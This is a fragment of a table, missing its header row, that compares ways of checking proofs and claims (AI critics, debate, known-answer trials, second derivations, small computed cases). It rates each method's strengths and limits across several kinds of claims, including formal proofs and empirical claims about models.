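|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI critics | Find many errors in prose proofs; a kernel is better for formal ones | Can suggest missing conditions, which Lean can then confirm | Can propose counterexamples, but people must agree that they count | Can point out weak experiments; largely untested |
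| Debate | Saves little work on long deductions | Can narrow a dispute to one line | Helps only if judges agree about the case | Suits claims with many separate pieces of evidence, but not shared assumptions |
| Trials with known answers | Measure how many bad proofs a reviewer catches | Measure how many altered statements a reviewer catches | Cover only faults that people already understand | Need past claims about models that later tests settled |
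| Second derivation | Adds little after a kernel check | Can expose ambiguous wording | Gives useful disagreements; agreement is weak if the solvers learned from the same texts | Helps if the second team uses different experiments |
| Small computed cases | Can contradict a false theorem about simple agents | Can expose trivial or impossible conditions | Find faults in simple agents that act on proofs, but miss endless cases | No direct help, because neural networks don't act on proofs |
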